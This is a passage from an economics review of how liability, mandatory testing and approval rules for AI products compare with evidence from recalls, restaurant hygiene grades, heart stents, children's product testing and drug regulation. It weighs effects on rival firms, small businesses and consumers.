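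Guerreiro and colleagues prove that full liability, which makes the developer pay for all the harm, leads to the best outcome for society when the developer and society agree about the risks. For example, a developer that expected to pay $30 per user would run a trial before deciding whether to release the chatbot to everyone.

But if the developer is more optimistic and thinks the chance of harm is only 10%, it expects to pay $10 per user and keep the other $10, so it releases the chatbot to everyone. Liability can also fail when the developer cannot pay for all the damage. If it can lose no more than its $20 of revenue per user, it expects to pay only $6 per user when the chance of harm is 30%.

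If a tax on expected harm is charged in advance, the right amount depends partly on the developer's private opinion, so a developer could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that mandatory trials followed by regulatory approval avoid these problems. The regulator chooses the size of the trial and decides whether to allow wider release, so it does not need to know what the developer believes. The policy also works when the developer cannot pay for all the harm, or when users ignore harm the product does to them. When the expected harm is low enough, the best policy is to allow release without a trial.

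An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), reached a different conclusion. As revised in January 2024, it found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even if developers could not pay for all the harm.

The chatbot example shows how the combination could work. If the trial reveals $100 of harm per user, the developer knows that it would have to hand over all its revenue if it released the chatbot. It then gains nothing from a release, so the regulator does not need to forbid one. The main drawback of testing in that version was the delay to wider release, which was a small drawback when the first period mattered little compared with the second.

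Two changes in assumptions help explain the new conclusion. The earlier version assumed that a test fully revealed the harm and that everyone agreed about the risks beforehand. In the 2026 version, some uncertainty and disagreement can remain after the test, so an optimistic developer facing only liability may still want to proceed after a worrying result.

In the earlier model, the developer also chose how novel, and therefore how risky, to make its product. Approval rules could stop a dangerous release but still left developers with an incentive to create products that were too risky. Liability made them consider the harm when they designed the product. Guerreiro and colleagues' September 2024 revision likewise found that testing and approval did not guarantee an efficient outcome, because developers might choose the wrong level of innovation. Developers in the 2026 model do not make this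 choice. The model therefore supports using trials and approval to decide whether to release a finished product, but it does not show that they lead developers to build safer ones. Liability may still be useful for that.

The 2026 result has other limits. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so by their measure the regulator cannot be too pessimistic. If the developer's optimism were justified, the same policy could keep a valuable product off the market. The model also assumes that the developer can withdraw the product after a trial, which is true of a chatbot that the company runs itself but not of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

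The trial has no fixed cost, and the model leaves out the possibility of a careless or biased tester. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability may work well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited, and courts can enforce payment.

### Why the models reach different conclusions

In all three models, safety can be too low because a firm pays for precautions while others receive some of the benefit. Those others are business partners in Laufer and colleagues' model and in Tsoy's, and members of the public in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

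The models also suggest that a rule governing one decision can fail because it leaves other decisions unregulated. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the maker of the underlying AI model can respond to a minimum safety standard for downstream firms by doing less on safety itself. In Tsoy's paper, downstream firms can offset a rule on upstream firms by cutting their own training. In the earlier version of Guerreiro and colleagues' paper, a developer that needed approval could still choose too risky a design.

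Whether firms gain from a safety rule depends largely on whether it also binds someone whose behaviour affects them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, setting a minimum safety level for each of the two firms can benefit both, because each gains when the other does more. The downstream firms in Tsoy's model already spend more on safety than is best for their combined profit, so forcing them to spend still more can reduce it. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer has no partner or rival and could run the required trial without a law, so by its own estimate a law requiring the trial cannot make it better off.

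The models are less informative about gains to users. Laufer and colleagues do not model users as separate players, and Tsoy's measure of welfare leaves out harm from accidents. Guerreiro and colleagues include such harm, but their developer is a monopolist that charges users as much as they are willing to pay. When users understand the risks to themselves, they gain from the rule only because other people's use of the product harms them less.

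Each of the main models also has only one AI model maker, so none can show whether a rule would help one frontier developer at the expense of another. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt come closer by modeling how safety requirements affect new entrants.

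## Sales and share-price studies of failures that hurt rivals

A law that prevents one firm's product from failing can help its rivals, because a failure can make customers distrust similar products from other firms (a reputation spillover). It can also hurt rivals, because they miss out on customers who would have switched to them after the failure (business stealing). Economists have looked for both effects in sales records and share prices after recalls of toys, cars and drugs.

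### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. Share prices move every day for many reasons, so the researcher first works out how the company's shares usually move with the market. Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis, uses 120 trading days ending shortly before each recall. The market's movement on the day of the news then gives a predicted return for the company, and the gap between the actual and predicted returns is the abnormal return:

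abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* and *b* are the estimates from the earlier period. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.5, so the shares normally rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day of a recall and the shares fall 2%, the abnormal return is −3.5%. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors reacted slowly. To study a rival, they repeat the calculation for the rival's shares on the same dates.

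The method works badly when other news arrives in the same few days or when investors already expected the event. The choice of index can also distort the result. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD also rises, so comparing Intel with the index overstates Intel's loss. If AMD's shares fall on the news instead, the comparison understates the loss.

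A share price reflects everything investors think will affect future profit. A rival's shares may fall because investors expect lower sales or a costly new regulation, so only sales data can show what buyers did.

### The 2007 toy recalls

The best-known study of harm to innocent rivals uses sales and share-price data to examine the US toy recalls of 2007. That year the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. About half of the toy recalls were for lead, and 95% involved toys from China. Nearly all infant and preschool toys sold in the United States came from China, so parents had some reason to distrust toys that had not been recalled.

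In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) studied sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007, using estimates that the market research firm NPD Group had built from a large panel of shoppers. About half of toy sales come at Christmas, so a recall in June may not affect purchases until December. The researchers therefore compared sales in the last three months of each year. They separated makers with no recall from makers with a recall and, for makers with a recall, separated the type of toy recalled from the maker's other types.

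Makers with no recall sold about 25% fewer toys at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. Makers that had a recall sold about 30% less of the affected type of toy, relative to their other types. Those other types did better than the toys of makers with no recall at all. Adding up the estimated effects gives a rather surprising picture:

| Toys | Units sold, Christmas 2007 against 2005 |
|---|---:|
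| Makers with no recall | −24% |
| Makers with a recall, affected type of toy | −24% |
| Makers with a recall, other types of toy | +6% |

On these imprecise estimates, makers with no recalls did no better than recalling makers did in the types of toy those makers had recalled. Freedman and colleagues suggest that large makers such as Mattel could steer buyers towards their unaffected lines, or spend money repairing their reputations. Parents may also not have known which company made which toy.

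The 25% figure is uncertain because the scare could have affected all similar toys, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Freedman and colleagues point out that book sales were flat and video game sales rose over the same period, so a general slump in spending is an unlikely explanation. In a poll that October, a third of American adults said they would buy fewer toys because of the recalls. But a government survey found that average household spending on a broader category, including games and craft supplies, rose from $57 in the last quarter of 2006 to $73 a year later. Parents may have bought fewer but more expensive toys. Freedman and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data how much of the fall the recalls caused.

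The size of the fall also depends on the measure. Total unit sales of infant and preschool toys were 13% lower at Christmas 2007 than a year earlier, or about 25% lower after adjusting for how strongly sales had started each year. Among makers with no recalls, VTech sold 1% more units than the previous Christmas, while Tomy sold 60% fewer. About 90% of Tomy's preschool toys were vehicles, the same type of toy as the Thomas the Tank Engine trains that another maker, RC2, had recalled for lead paint.

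The share-price evidence is more favourable to the makers without recalls. Freedman and colleagues built one index of seven listed toy makers that had a recall in 2007 and another of eleven that did not. From May 22 to the end of the year, the first fell 25.6% and the second 7.6%, while the wider market showed no such break. May 22 was the peak, however, so measuring from that date makes the falls look worse. The makers without recalls had gained 31.1% between early January and May 22, so they still finished the year about 21% up, while those with recalls finished about 11% down.

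In the event study, companies that announced a recall in 2007 had an average abnormal return of −0.37% over three days, which could easily be due to chance. Freedman and colleagues could not isolate the effect on rivals because 23 of the 25 recalls they studied had another recall within the same 21-day window. They conclude that investors gradually came to see an industry-wide problem, but they cannot tell whether investors feared lower demand or costlier regulation.

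Freedman and colleagues infer that, from the industry's point of view, firms invest too little in safety, because a maker that prevents a scandal protects its competitors' sales as well as its own but pays the whole cost of prevention. For example, if better paint checks cost a toy maker $5 million and averted a scandal that would cost it $3 million and its competitors $10 million, the industry would gain $8 million but the maker would lose $2 million, so it would not add the checks. NBER's summary of the study, *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*, has the more cautious wording that investments "may be too low".

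The toy makers seem mostly to have lost from each other's failures, because they shared a practice that parents had come to distrust. The reverse happens in Tsoy's model, where business stealing leads downstream AI firms to spend more on safety than is best for their industry. Firms hurt by each other's failures have a reason to want common standards, as Freedman and colleagues say. Small makers may want them most, since a company that makes only one type of toy has nothing else to sell if parents stop buying it.

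### Cars and drugs

Evidence from other products is less consistent. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied drug and car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* and found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of a recall. According to Stephan, the recalling company's share price fell by an average of 2.48% over eleven days in the study's 63 car recalls, and competitors also lost significantly.

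Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car data. They reclassified some of it and dropped recalls that overlapped with others, since a company's fall after its own recall can look like a spillover from a competitor's. In the remaining 29 recalls, the recalling companies' average loss shrank to 0.31%, indistinguishable from zero, and the effect on competitors disappeared. A sample of 29 could miss a modest effect, but the result doesn't support the original finding. Stephan's own study of 201 larger recalls between 1980 and 2016 found no average effect on the recalling companies, possibly because investors now expect car recalls and have already allowed for them. The study did not look at rivals.

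A broader sample points weakly towards harm to rivals. In a preliminary draft, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013) examined 816 US recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods from 2006 to 2010. The recalling companies lost an average of 1.72% of their market value over eleven days, or about $286 million each. Their main suppliers lost 1.23%, and their rivals had slightly negative returns. Rivals also tended to do worse when the recalling company did worse. Kini and colleagues take this as a sign that the recalls were bad news for the whole industry, and suggest that investors may have been expecting tighter regulation.

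An older drug study makes that explanation more plausible. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, looked at drugs withdrawn shortly before the United States tightened its drug-testing law in 1962. News of dangerous side effects lowered share prices across the industry, but sales of other drugs did not fall, and neither did the shares of European drug makers that did little business in America. In the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, only the makers of the recalled drugs lost value. Dranove and Olsen conclude that the evidence fits investors fearing costly new testing rules. If so, rivals' share prices fell because of the expected cost of a mandate, not because of damage to their reputations.

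Rivals sometimes gain when a product fails. In September 1997, manufacturers withdrew Pondimin and Redux, two diet drugs used in the popular fen-phen combination, because of potentially fatal side effects. *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* reports that patients on the remaining diet drugs became more likely to quit, a negative spillover, but that overall use of those drugs rose. Patients still wanted to lose weight, and enough of them switched to the remaining drugs to more than offset those who quit.

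In *Stock market reactions to US Consumer Product Safety Commission enforcement actions*, Ameer and Othman (2023) still described earlier findings on recalls as mixed, which they attributed to the studies' concentration on cars and drugs.

### Whose failure buyers think it was

How buyers interpret a failure may explain much of the disagreement about its effect on rivals. Buyers who blame one company's carelessness will go to a competitor, while those who think the failure is typical of the product may buy a different kind of product or nothing at all.

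Two of the toy recalls were followed by opposite changes in rivals' sales of toys based on the same character. After RC2 recalled its Thomas trains, its sales of Thomas vehicles fell 58.5%, adjusted for how the year began. Other companies' sales of Thomas vehicles fell 42.9%, although RC2's recall did not cover them. Their sales of other types of toys with no Thomas connection fell 21%. When Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures, its sales of Dora figures and playsets fell 53%, but other companies' sales of Dora toys rose by more than 40%. Freedman and colleagues note that most Thomas toys are trains or train accessories, while the other Dora toys included umbrellas and a toy kitchen. A parent could reasonably think that a painted train from another company carried the same risk and that an umbrella did not.

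Early studies of car sales, which Freedman and colleagues cite, similarly found that a recall reduced demand for other makers' cars of about the same size, but not for the recalling company's other models.

Both effects can occur at once, as they did with the diet drugs, and whether a rival gains or loses depends on which is larger. Suppose a chatbot loses 100,000 users after a scandal, and 60,000 of them move to a competitor that already has a million. The competitor gains users overall only if the scandal makes fewer than 6% of its existing users give up chatbots. If 2% give up, it has a net gain of 40,000 users, and if 10% do, it has a net loss of 40,000. A market leader can therefore lose customers overall when a tiny firm's product fails, because even a small share of the leader's customers can outnumber all of the tiny firm's.

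For AI products, the shared practice could be a shared model. If two school chatbots run on the same model, a school that hears of a dangerous answer from one has good reason to worry about the other. The school has much less reason to worry about a company's competitors if the fault is in that company's own age checks.

### What AI incidents have done to competitors

Few studies measure how an AI failure affects other companies. In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) ran an event study on five US financial companies that had AI incidents. The companies' average abnormal loss was 21.04%, and the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

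Neither number is strong evidence about AI developers. The 21% loss is an average of only five companies, so one disastrous case can dominate it, and it is far larger than the 1.72% that Kini and colleagues found for ordinary recalls. The industry's loss is so small that unrelated news could account for it. The rivals were other banks and financial firms, so the result does not show whether customers lost trust in the AI systems or in the companies that made them.

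Share prices of AI companies can react to news about a competitor. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares the market's response to two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Shares in Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, fell 35.1% after Kimi K3 came out. But that was a reaction to a rival's success rather than a failure, and other important news arrived during both periods. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but prices mostly moved between January 24 and 27, so a study that looked only at the release date would have missed most of the reaction.

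Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, left the market after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Its exit removed a competitor for the remaining operators, but the crash may also have made passengers and regulators warier of all driverless cars. A single case is not enough to separate these effects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of competing AI developers in which bad publicity makes some of a developer's users look at alternatives. The simulation assumes this behavior, so it is not evidence that real users respond this way.

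Chatbot harms and image-generation scandals are in some ways harder to study than toy recalls. Alphabet's share price reflects advertising and cloud computing as well as its chatbot, so even a serious loss of chatbot users might barely affect it. Usage data would be better, but developers release new models so often that a rival's growth after a scandal may have another cause. A convincing study would compare products that resemble the failed one with products that do not, as Freedman and colleagues did with Thomas and Dora toys. It would also need to count people who stopped using any AI product for what the failed one did.

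### From the cost of failure to the value of testing

Even a perfect recall study would measure only what a failure costs. Calculating what rivals gain from a testing mandate also requires knowing how many failures the mandate prevents and their compliance costs.

Suppose a public failure at one chatbot developer would cost a careful competitor $10 million, and there is a 10% chance of such a failure each year. A mandate requires the competitor to buy a $200,000 annual audit. If the mandate cuts the chance of failure to 6%, the competitor avoids an average loss of $400,000 a year, for a net gain of $200,000. If it cuts the chance only to 9%, the competitor avoids an average loss of $100,000, for a net loss of $100,000. Researchers could estimate the $10 million from a recall study, but not the other figures. If the failure would instead have brought the competitor new customers, as the diet-drug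 withdrawals did, the competitor would lose from the mandate even if the audit were free, because the mandate would make that gain less likely.

Testing can also increase the number of public failures, at least for a time. Freedman and colleagues observe that parents may discover a choking hazard through ordinary use, but that lead paint is found only through testing. Testing before sale could prevent a scare by keeping such toys out of the shops. But if a mandate covers products already on sale, the tests could start a scare, and careful firms might lose sales too.

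If Dranove and Olsen are right about the 1960s, share-price studies have another problem, because part of rivals' losses after a failure may be the expected cost of new testing rules. Passing those rules before a failure would not spare rivals that cost, since they would start paying it sooner.

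## Before-and-after studies of compulsory testing in other industries

Recall studies don't settle what benefits and drawbacks a testing law itself has. Governments have already required outside checks on restaurants, medical devices, children's products and drugs, so researchers can study what happened afterwards.

A plain before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change at the same time. Researchers therefore compare the change in the group the rule covered with the change in a similar group it did not cover, a method called difference-in-differences. If food poisoning falls by 15% in a county that grades its restaurants and by 10% in neighboring counties, researchers attribute the difference of 5 percentage points to the grades. The result depends heavily on the choice of comparison group, which is the main point of dispute about the best-known study of this kind.

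### Restaurant grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show viewers dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Restaurants that scored 90 or more out of 100 received an A, those in the 80s a B, and those in the 70s a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 received a card showing their numerical score.

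County inspectors had already been checking restaurants about twice a year for many years. The rule made the results of this compulsory test public, so its effects come from publicity rather than from testing.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors issued the first hygiene grade cards at different times, so restaurants still waiting for one served as a comparison group. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For a restaurant with the average revenue of about $260,000 a year, an A raised annual revenue by nearly $15,000.

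Average revenue also rose, so the restaurants with an A did not gain only by taking money from the others. Jin and Leslie found signs that restaurant employment in Los Angeles rose too, which suggests that people ate out more. Restaurant prices in the area fell relative to those in other large metropolitan areas. Jin and Leslie suggest that the cards made diners more willing to try unfamiliar places and that this increased competition. By the end of 1998 about 70% of restaurants scored above 90, so most could display the same grade. This resembles the theoretical case in which tests show that products are similar, which pushes prices down. The effect on profits is unknown, because the study had no data on what restaurants spent on cleaning and repairs.

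Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make display compulsory. In cities that had not yet done so, restaurants received a card but could hide it. Restaurants with an A gained 3.3% in revenue in these cities, but Jin and Leslie could not distinguish the revenue effects of an A, a B and a C. Under the unraveling argument, diners should have assumed the worst about a restaurant with no card in the window. Jin and Leslie think many diners had heard only about the compulsory rule and took a missing card to mean that inspectors had not yet visited. A mandate can therefore help good firms when buyers don't assume the worst about firms that disclose nothing.

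Restaurants also seem to have become cleaner, though not by as much as their scores rose. The average score went from about 75 to 90, but much of the increase came from changes in how the county calculated scores. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to compulsory cards, and some of that may be leniency. After the cards arrived, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a small violation to spare them a B. But violations involving the building, such as poor ventilation, fell by the equivalent of 19%. Inspectors would find these harder to ignore, because a colleague might notice them at the next visit.

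Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, using the rest of California and other digestive disorders as comparisons. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates over adoption and found that officials and commentators cited Jin and Leslie's result in 61% of them.

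Ho and colleagues planned to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of a grading system they designed for Seattle and the surrounding county. But admissions varied too much from year to year to reveal even a 20% effect reliably, so they went back to the Los Angeles data to see why that study had found one. They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the cases of illness that doctors and laboratories must report to the state.

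The longer record showed that a huge salmonella outbreak hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards, and they fell in neighbouring counties too. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

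Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998, and found an equally large "effect". When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected a flaw in the original model, the effect disappeared. The model had wrongly assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, where they moved in opposite directions.

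Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state, but acknowledge that the fall is pronounced against central and northern California and statistically insignificant against the rest of Southern California. Cleaner restaurants in Los Angeles could have hidden a real effect by also protecting visitors from nearby counties, but San Diego is 120 miles away, and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of such spillovers. The southern counties are the fairer comparison because they had the same outbreak, and that comparison gives no good evidence that the cards prevented illness.

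Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and revenue, so the original study is still better evidence that public grades reward clean restaurants than that they protect diners' health.

### Heart stents in Europe and the United States

Restaurant cards did not change how much testing took place, but researchers can study the effect of requiring more testing in medical devices, because the United States requires much more evidence than Europe before a high-risk device goes on sale. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the two systems using coronary stents, small mesh tubes that doctors insert to treat narrowed heart arteries. The data cover 2004 to 2013 and include monthly prices and quantities from 372 American hospitals and 416 in five European countries.

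In Europe, a maker could choose among more than 70 private certifiers, known as notified bodies, which checked that a stent was safe and performed as intended. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also required proof that the stent was effective, usually from a large randomised trial. The FDA helped design these trials, made sure they met its standards and based its certification on the results. But makers ran and paid for the trials, so the American system was not third-party testing in the strict sense.

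| | United States | Europe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Makers selling stents, on average | 4 | 21 |
| Stents on sale, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
| Patients in those trials, median | 1,313 | 280 |
| Length of those trials, median | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents sold in both markets reached the United States an average of 10 months later than Europe, and drug-coated stents, the more advanced type, arrived 17 months later. In an average month, 49% of the stents that European doctors used were not yet available in the United States, and 23% never would be. The table overstates the difference in choice for any one patient, since a typical hospital used stents from three makers in the United States and five in Europe.

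European hospitals used some stents that were undergoing American trials and others that were not, which made it possible to test whether the extra evidence was useful. As the trials progressed, use of the first group rose and became steadier, as one would expect if doctors were learning which stents worked well. Use of the other stents showed neither change. Doctors apparently learned almost nothing about quality from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded how patients with each stent fared.

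To weigh this information against the delay, Grennan and Town built a model of how doctors choose stents. In the model, doctors estimate each stent's quality and dislike uncertainty about it. The model measures this uncertainty as a standard deviation, σ, the typical gap between a stent's true quality and the doctors' estimate. Each piece of evidence adds to precision, which is 1/σ². Before any testing, doctors know only how much stents vary in quality, which gives a precision of about 10.4. The tests that Europe requires add 18.8, and each month of an American trial adds 1.6. With the European tests and 12 months of an American trial, precision is about 48.5, and σ is 1/√48.5, or 0.14.

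| Evidence before sale | Uncertainty (σ) | Average disappointment per stent |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.31 | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 0.19 | $560 |
| Plus 6 months of American trials | 0.16 | $429 |
| Plus 12 months | 0.14 | $348 |
| Plus 18 months | 0.13 | $292 |
| Plus 30 months | 0.11 | $221 |

The last column shows how far the chosen stent falls short of what the doctor expected, in dollars of benefit to the patient. Doctors' estimates are right on average, but the shortfall arises because they pick the stent that looks best, which is often one they have overrated. The first six months of American trials reduce the shortfall by $131, and the last twelve by only $71.

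As these benefits shrink, each extra month of testing still delays patients' access to a new stent and costs its maker about $1.6 million. Some makers may decide that a stent is not worth testing. Grennan and Town therefore calculated results for two extremes. In one, makers test every stent, and patients only have to wait longer. In the other, makers abandon any stent whose expected profit would not cover the cost of the trials.

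Consumer surplus was highest when trials ran 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required. It rose by 6.7% if makers tested every stent and by 5.2% if they abandoned unprofitable ones. With 12 extra months of trials, 76 new stents reached the market over ten years in the first case and 32 in the second. Consumer surplus differed little despite this gap because the first stents that makers gave up tended to be the worse ones. Grennan and Town conclude that American policy was close to the best available and that Europe required too little testing.

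Europe's less strict rules were partly justified, because European doctors could read the results of American trials without their patients having to wait for them. Grennan and Town estimate that total surplus in Europe would have fallen by 6.4% if the United States had stopped requiring the extra trials. They also estimate that, with the American results available, stricter European rules would have raised consumer surplus by only 2% to 3%.

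Longer trials had mixed effects on makers. Those with stents already on sale gained because new competitors arrived later. Makers of new stents had to pay for the trials, and the cost was the greatest burden for products for unusual cases, such as very small arteries, because these had few potential buyers. Better information also led doctors to use more stents, which benefited any maker whose product passed.

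Both systems already required safety testing, so the comparison measures the value of further evidence about how well a stent works. The model's estimate for a market with no testing is an extrapolation. The calculations also hold prices at their observed levels and leave out any effect on early research, although a company might never invent a stent if it expected the trials to cost too much.

### Children's products after 2008

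The toy recalls of 2007 helped persuade Congress to pass the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. Makers and importers of children's products must now certify that each product meets the relevant safety rules, based on tests by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts. They must test again after any significant change to the design or materials, and otherwise every one to three years.

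Testing is a fixed cost for each product. Many of the available figures come from companies' comments in CPSC's *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107*, which agency staff completed in May 2021. One importer considered selling a handmade German doll in quantities of 100 or fewer, but decided against it because testing would have cost $2,350, or at least $23.50 a doll. Another business said that the smallest makers rely heavily on exemptions and on their suppliers' tests. It said that testing every non-exempt item themselves would cost these makers more than $100 to $300 for many products, often 30% or more of their annual revenue, and would put them out of business.

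Even a cheap test can be a serious expense for a product with low sales. The agency's staff treat a cost above 1% of revenue as potentially significant. A maker that spends $200 a year to test a $25 toy has to sell more than 800 of them a year to keep the cost below 1%.

Large makers could also use their own laboratories. In 2009 the CPSC accepted several of Mattel's, under a provision for in-house laboratories that are protected from pressure by the rest of the company. Tests by a maker's own laboratory are not third-party tests in the usual sense, even if its staff are free to fail a product. A company that sells a few hundred dolls a year could not afford such a laboratory, so the provision was of little use to small competitors.

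The CPSC also eased the testing rules for small makers. It exempted materials such as untreated wood and most fabrics from lead testing, and it let companies rely on tests of components, so a maker could test one paint and use the result for every toy that carried it. One maker of about 1,000 wooden toys and gifts had expected to pay $1 million for each round of testing. Component testing reduced this to about $50,000.

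In August 2011 Congress exempted businesses below certain limits on revenue and output from some of the outside tests, and about 2,300 businesses registered for the exemption in 2019. It does not cover tests for some of the more serious hazards, such as those from pacifiers or from small parts that toddlers might choke on. It also leaves out companies that are slightly too big to qualify but too small to spread the cost of testing over many sales. A foreign maker's worldwide revenue counts towards the limit, which is one reason small importers of European toys found the exemption hard to use.

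Some products still disappeared from sale despite these measures. The wooden-toy maker dropped many low-volume designs because of testing costs, "not for safety reasons", and began to design new toys as additions to existing ones so that old and new could share tests. Suppliers of cribs reported that the testing rules and new crib standards had driven makers of custom cribs out of the market. Parents therefore had fewer products to choose from, and some of those they lost may have been safe.

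CPSC staff report that toy recalls fell from 172 in 2008 to 12 in the 2019 fiscal year, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the fall came from outside testing. The 2008 law that required the testing also set stricter limits on lead and other chemicals, and toy safety had drawn intense public attention in 2007. The number of recalls also depends on how hard regulators look for faults.

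The staff found no evidence that testing had made the industry more concentrated. Small businesses made up more than 98% of toy manufacturers, as they had in 2008, and the number of businesses with no employees had risen. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because these figures don't measure sales, and large companies could have taken a bigger share of the market while small ones remained just as numerous. Online shopping also made it easier to start a tiny business, which could have hidden losses caused by the rule.

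Several companies told the agency that they had benefited because the law removed cheap products that broke the safety rules. In this way, a mandate can protect careful firms from being undercut. But the agency received only five comments in its 2021 review, and businesses that had already closed were unlikely to send one. The staff recommended no changes to the rules but acknowledged that testing was still a significant burden for many small businesses.

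### Drugs after the 1962 amendments

Drug regulation provides the strongest evidence that a testing law can help large firms and hurt small ones. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required American drug makers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA authority over how they tested it. As with stents, the makers carried out the trials and the regulator judged the results.

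In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that research productivity, the new drugs a firm obtained for its research spending, fell drastically at smaller American firms and less sharply at larger ones. The larger firms also gained sales because their smaller competitors were producing fewer new drugs. For the largest firms, these extra sales more than made up for the loss in productivity.

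A large company can spread the cost of trials and the risk of failure over many drugs. It can also reuse what it learns about satisfying the regulator. A small company that depends on one or two drugs has neither advantage.

Dranove and Olsen found that share prices fell across the industry, which suggests that investors did not expect large companies to gain. They may have seen the cost of trials more clearly than the later weakening of competition. Both findings could also be right if some large companies gained while the average listed company lost.

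The effect on patients is disputed. In an influential 1973 study, Sam Peltzman concluded that the amendments significantly reduced welfare. Patients gained better information about new drugs but had fewer to choose from and waited longer for them. Grennan and Town contrast this with their own result for stents, noting that Peltzman studied a different product and period and did not ask how much testing would have been best. Perhaps requiring some proof of effectiveness helps patients, but the 1962 rules demanded too much.

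### What the four industries have in common

Buyers seem to respond most when test results are visible and simple. Los Angeles diners ignored hygiene scores until a letter grade appeared in the window. *Digitizing Disclosure* tested posting hygiene scores online in San Francisco, in partnership with the city and the review site Yelp. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and a prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to earn a second one.

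Stents fit this pattern badly. Few patients would have read the technical trial results, but patients still benefited because heart specialists read the results and chose on their behalf. A test result therefore needs to be clear to whoever makes the choice. Children's products are another exception, since a parent can benefit without seeing a test report if the law keeps dangerous toys out of the shops. A strong response from buyers does not guarantee better safety. Restaurant cards were the most visible test result in any of the four industries, but the evidence that they prevented illness is weak.

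Small firms tend to lose most when they must pay a fixed cost for each product. This happened to the makers of the German doll and the custom cribs, and probably to small drug companies. Restaurants had much less trouble because the county already inspected all of them and issued the cards itself. The number of restaurants subject to inspection rose from 19,590 to 22,652 between 1996 and 1998.

The children's products industry as a whole is the hardest case for this generalisation, because small businesses remained numerous despite the cost of testing each product. Exemptions and component testing explain part of this. The number of different products a company must test can also matter more than its size. A small company with one popular toy may find testing more affordable than a larger company with hundreds of slow-selling designs.

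Large drug companies and established stent makers gained when a rule weakened or delayed their competitors. The crib market shows that established firms do not always gain this way. Makers of custom cribs left the market, but the total number of crib suppliers rose slightly over the following decade, so new companies may have taken some of their sales. A new drug needs trials that take years and cost a great deal, whereas a new crib only has to pass a set of laboratory tests. Large firms are therefore more likely to gain from a competitor's exit when the same rule also makes that competitor hard to replace.

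Good firms can also gain without competitors leaving the market. Excluding restaurants that appeared to have closed did not significantly change Jin and Leslie's estimates of the improvement in hygiene, and restaurants with an A grade earned more while most of their competitors stayed open.

### What does not carry over to AI

Developers keep changing their AI models, whereas a stent stays the same after its trial. Children's products must be retested after any significant change, and a similar rule could mean almost constant testing for a chatbot. Restaurants are a closer comparison because a kitchen can become dirty the day after an inspection, so Los Angeles inspected them repeatedly and without warning.

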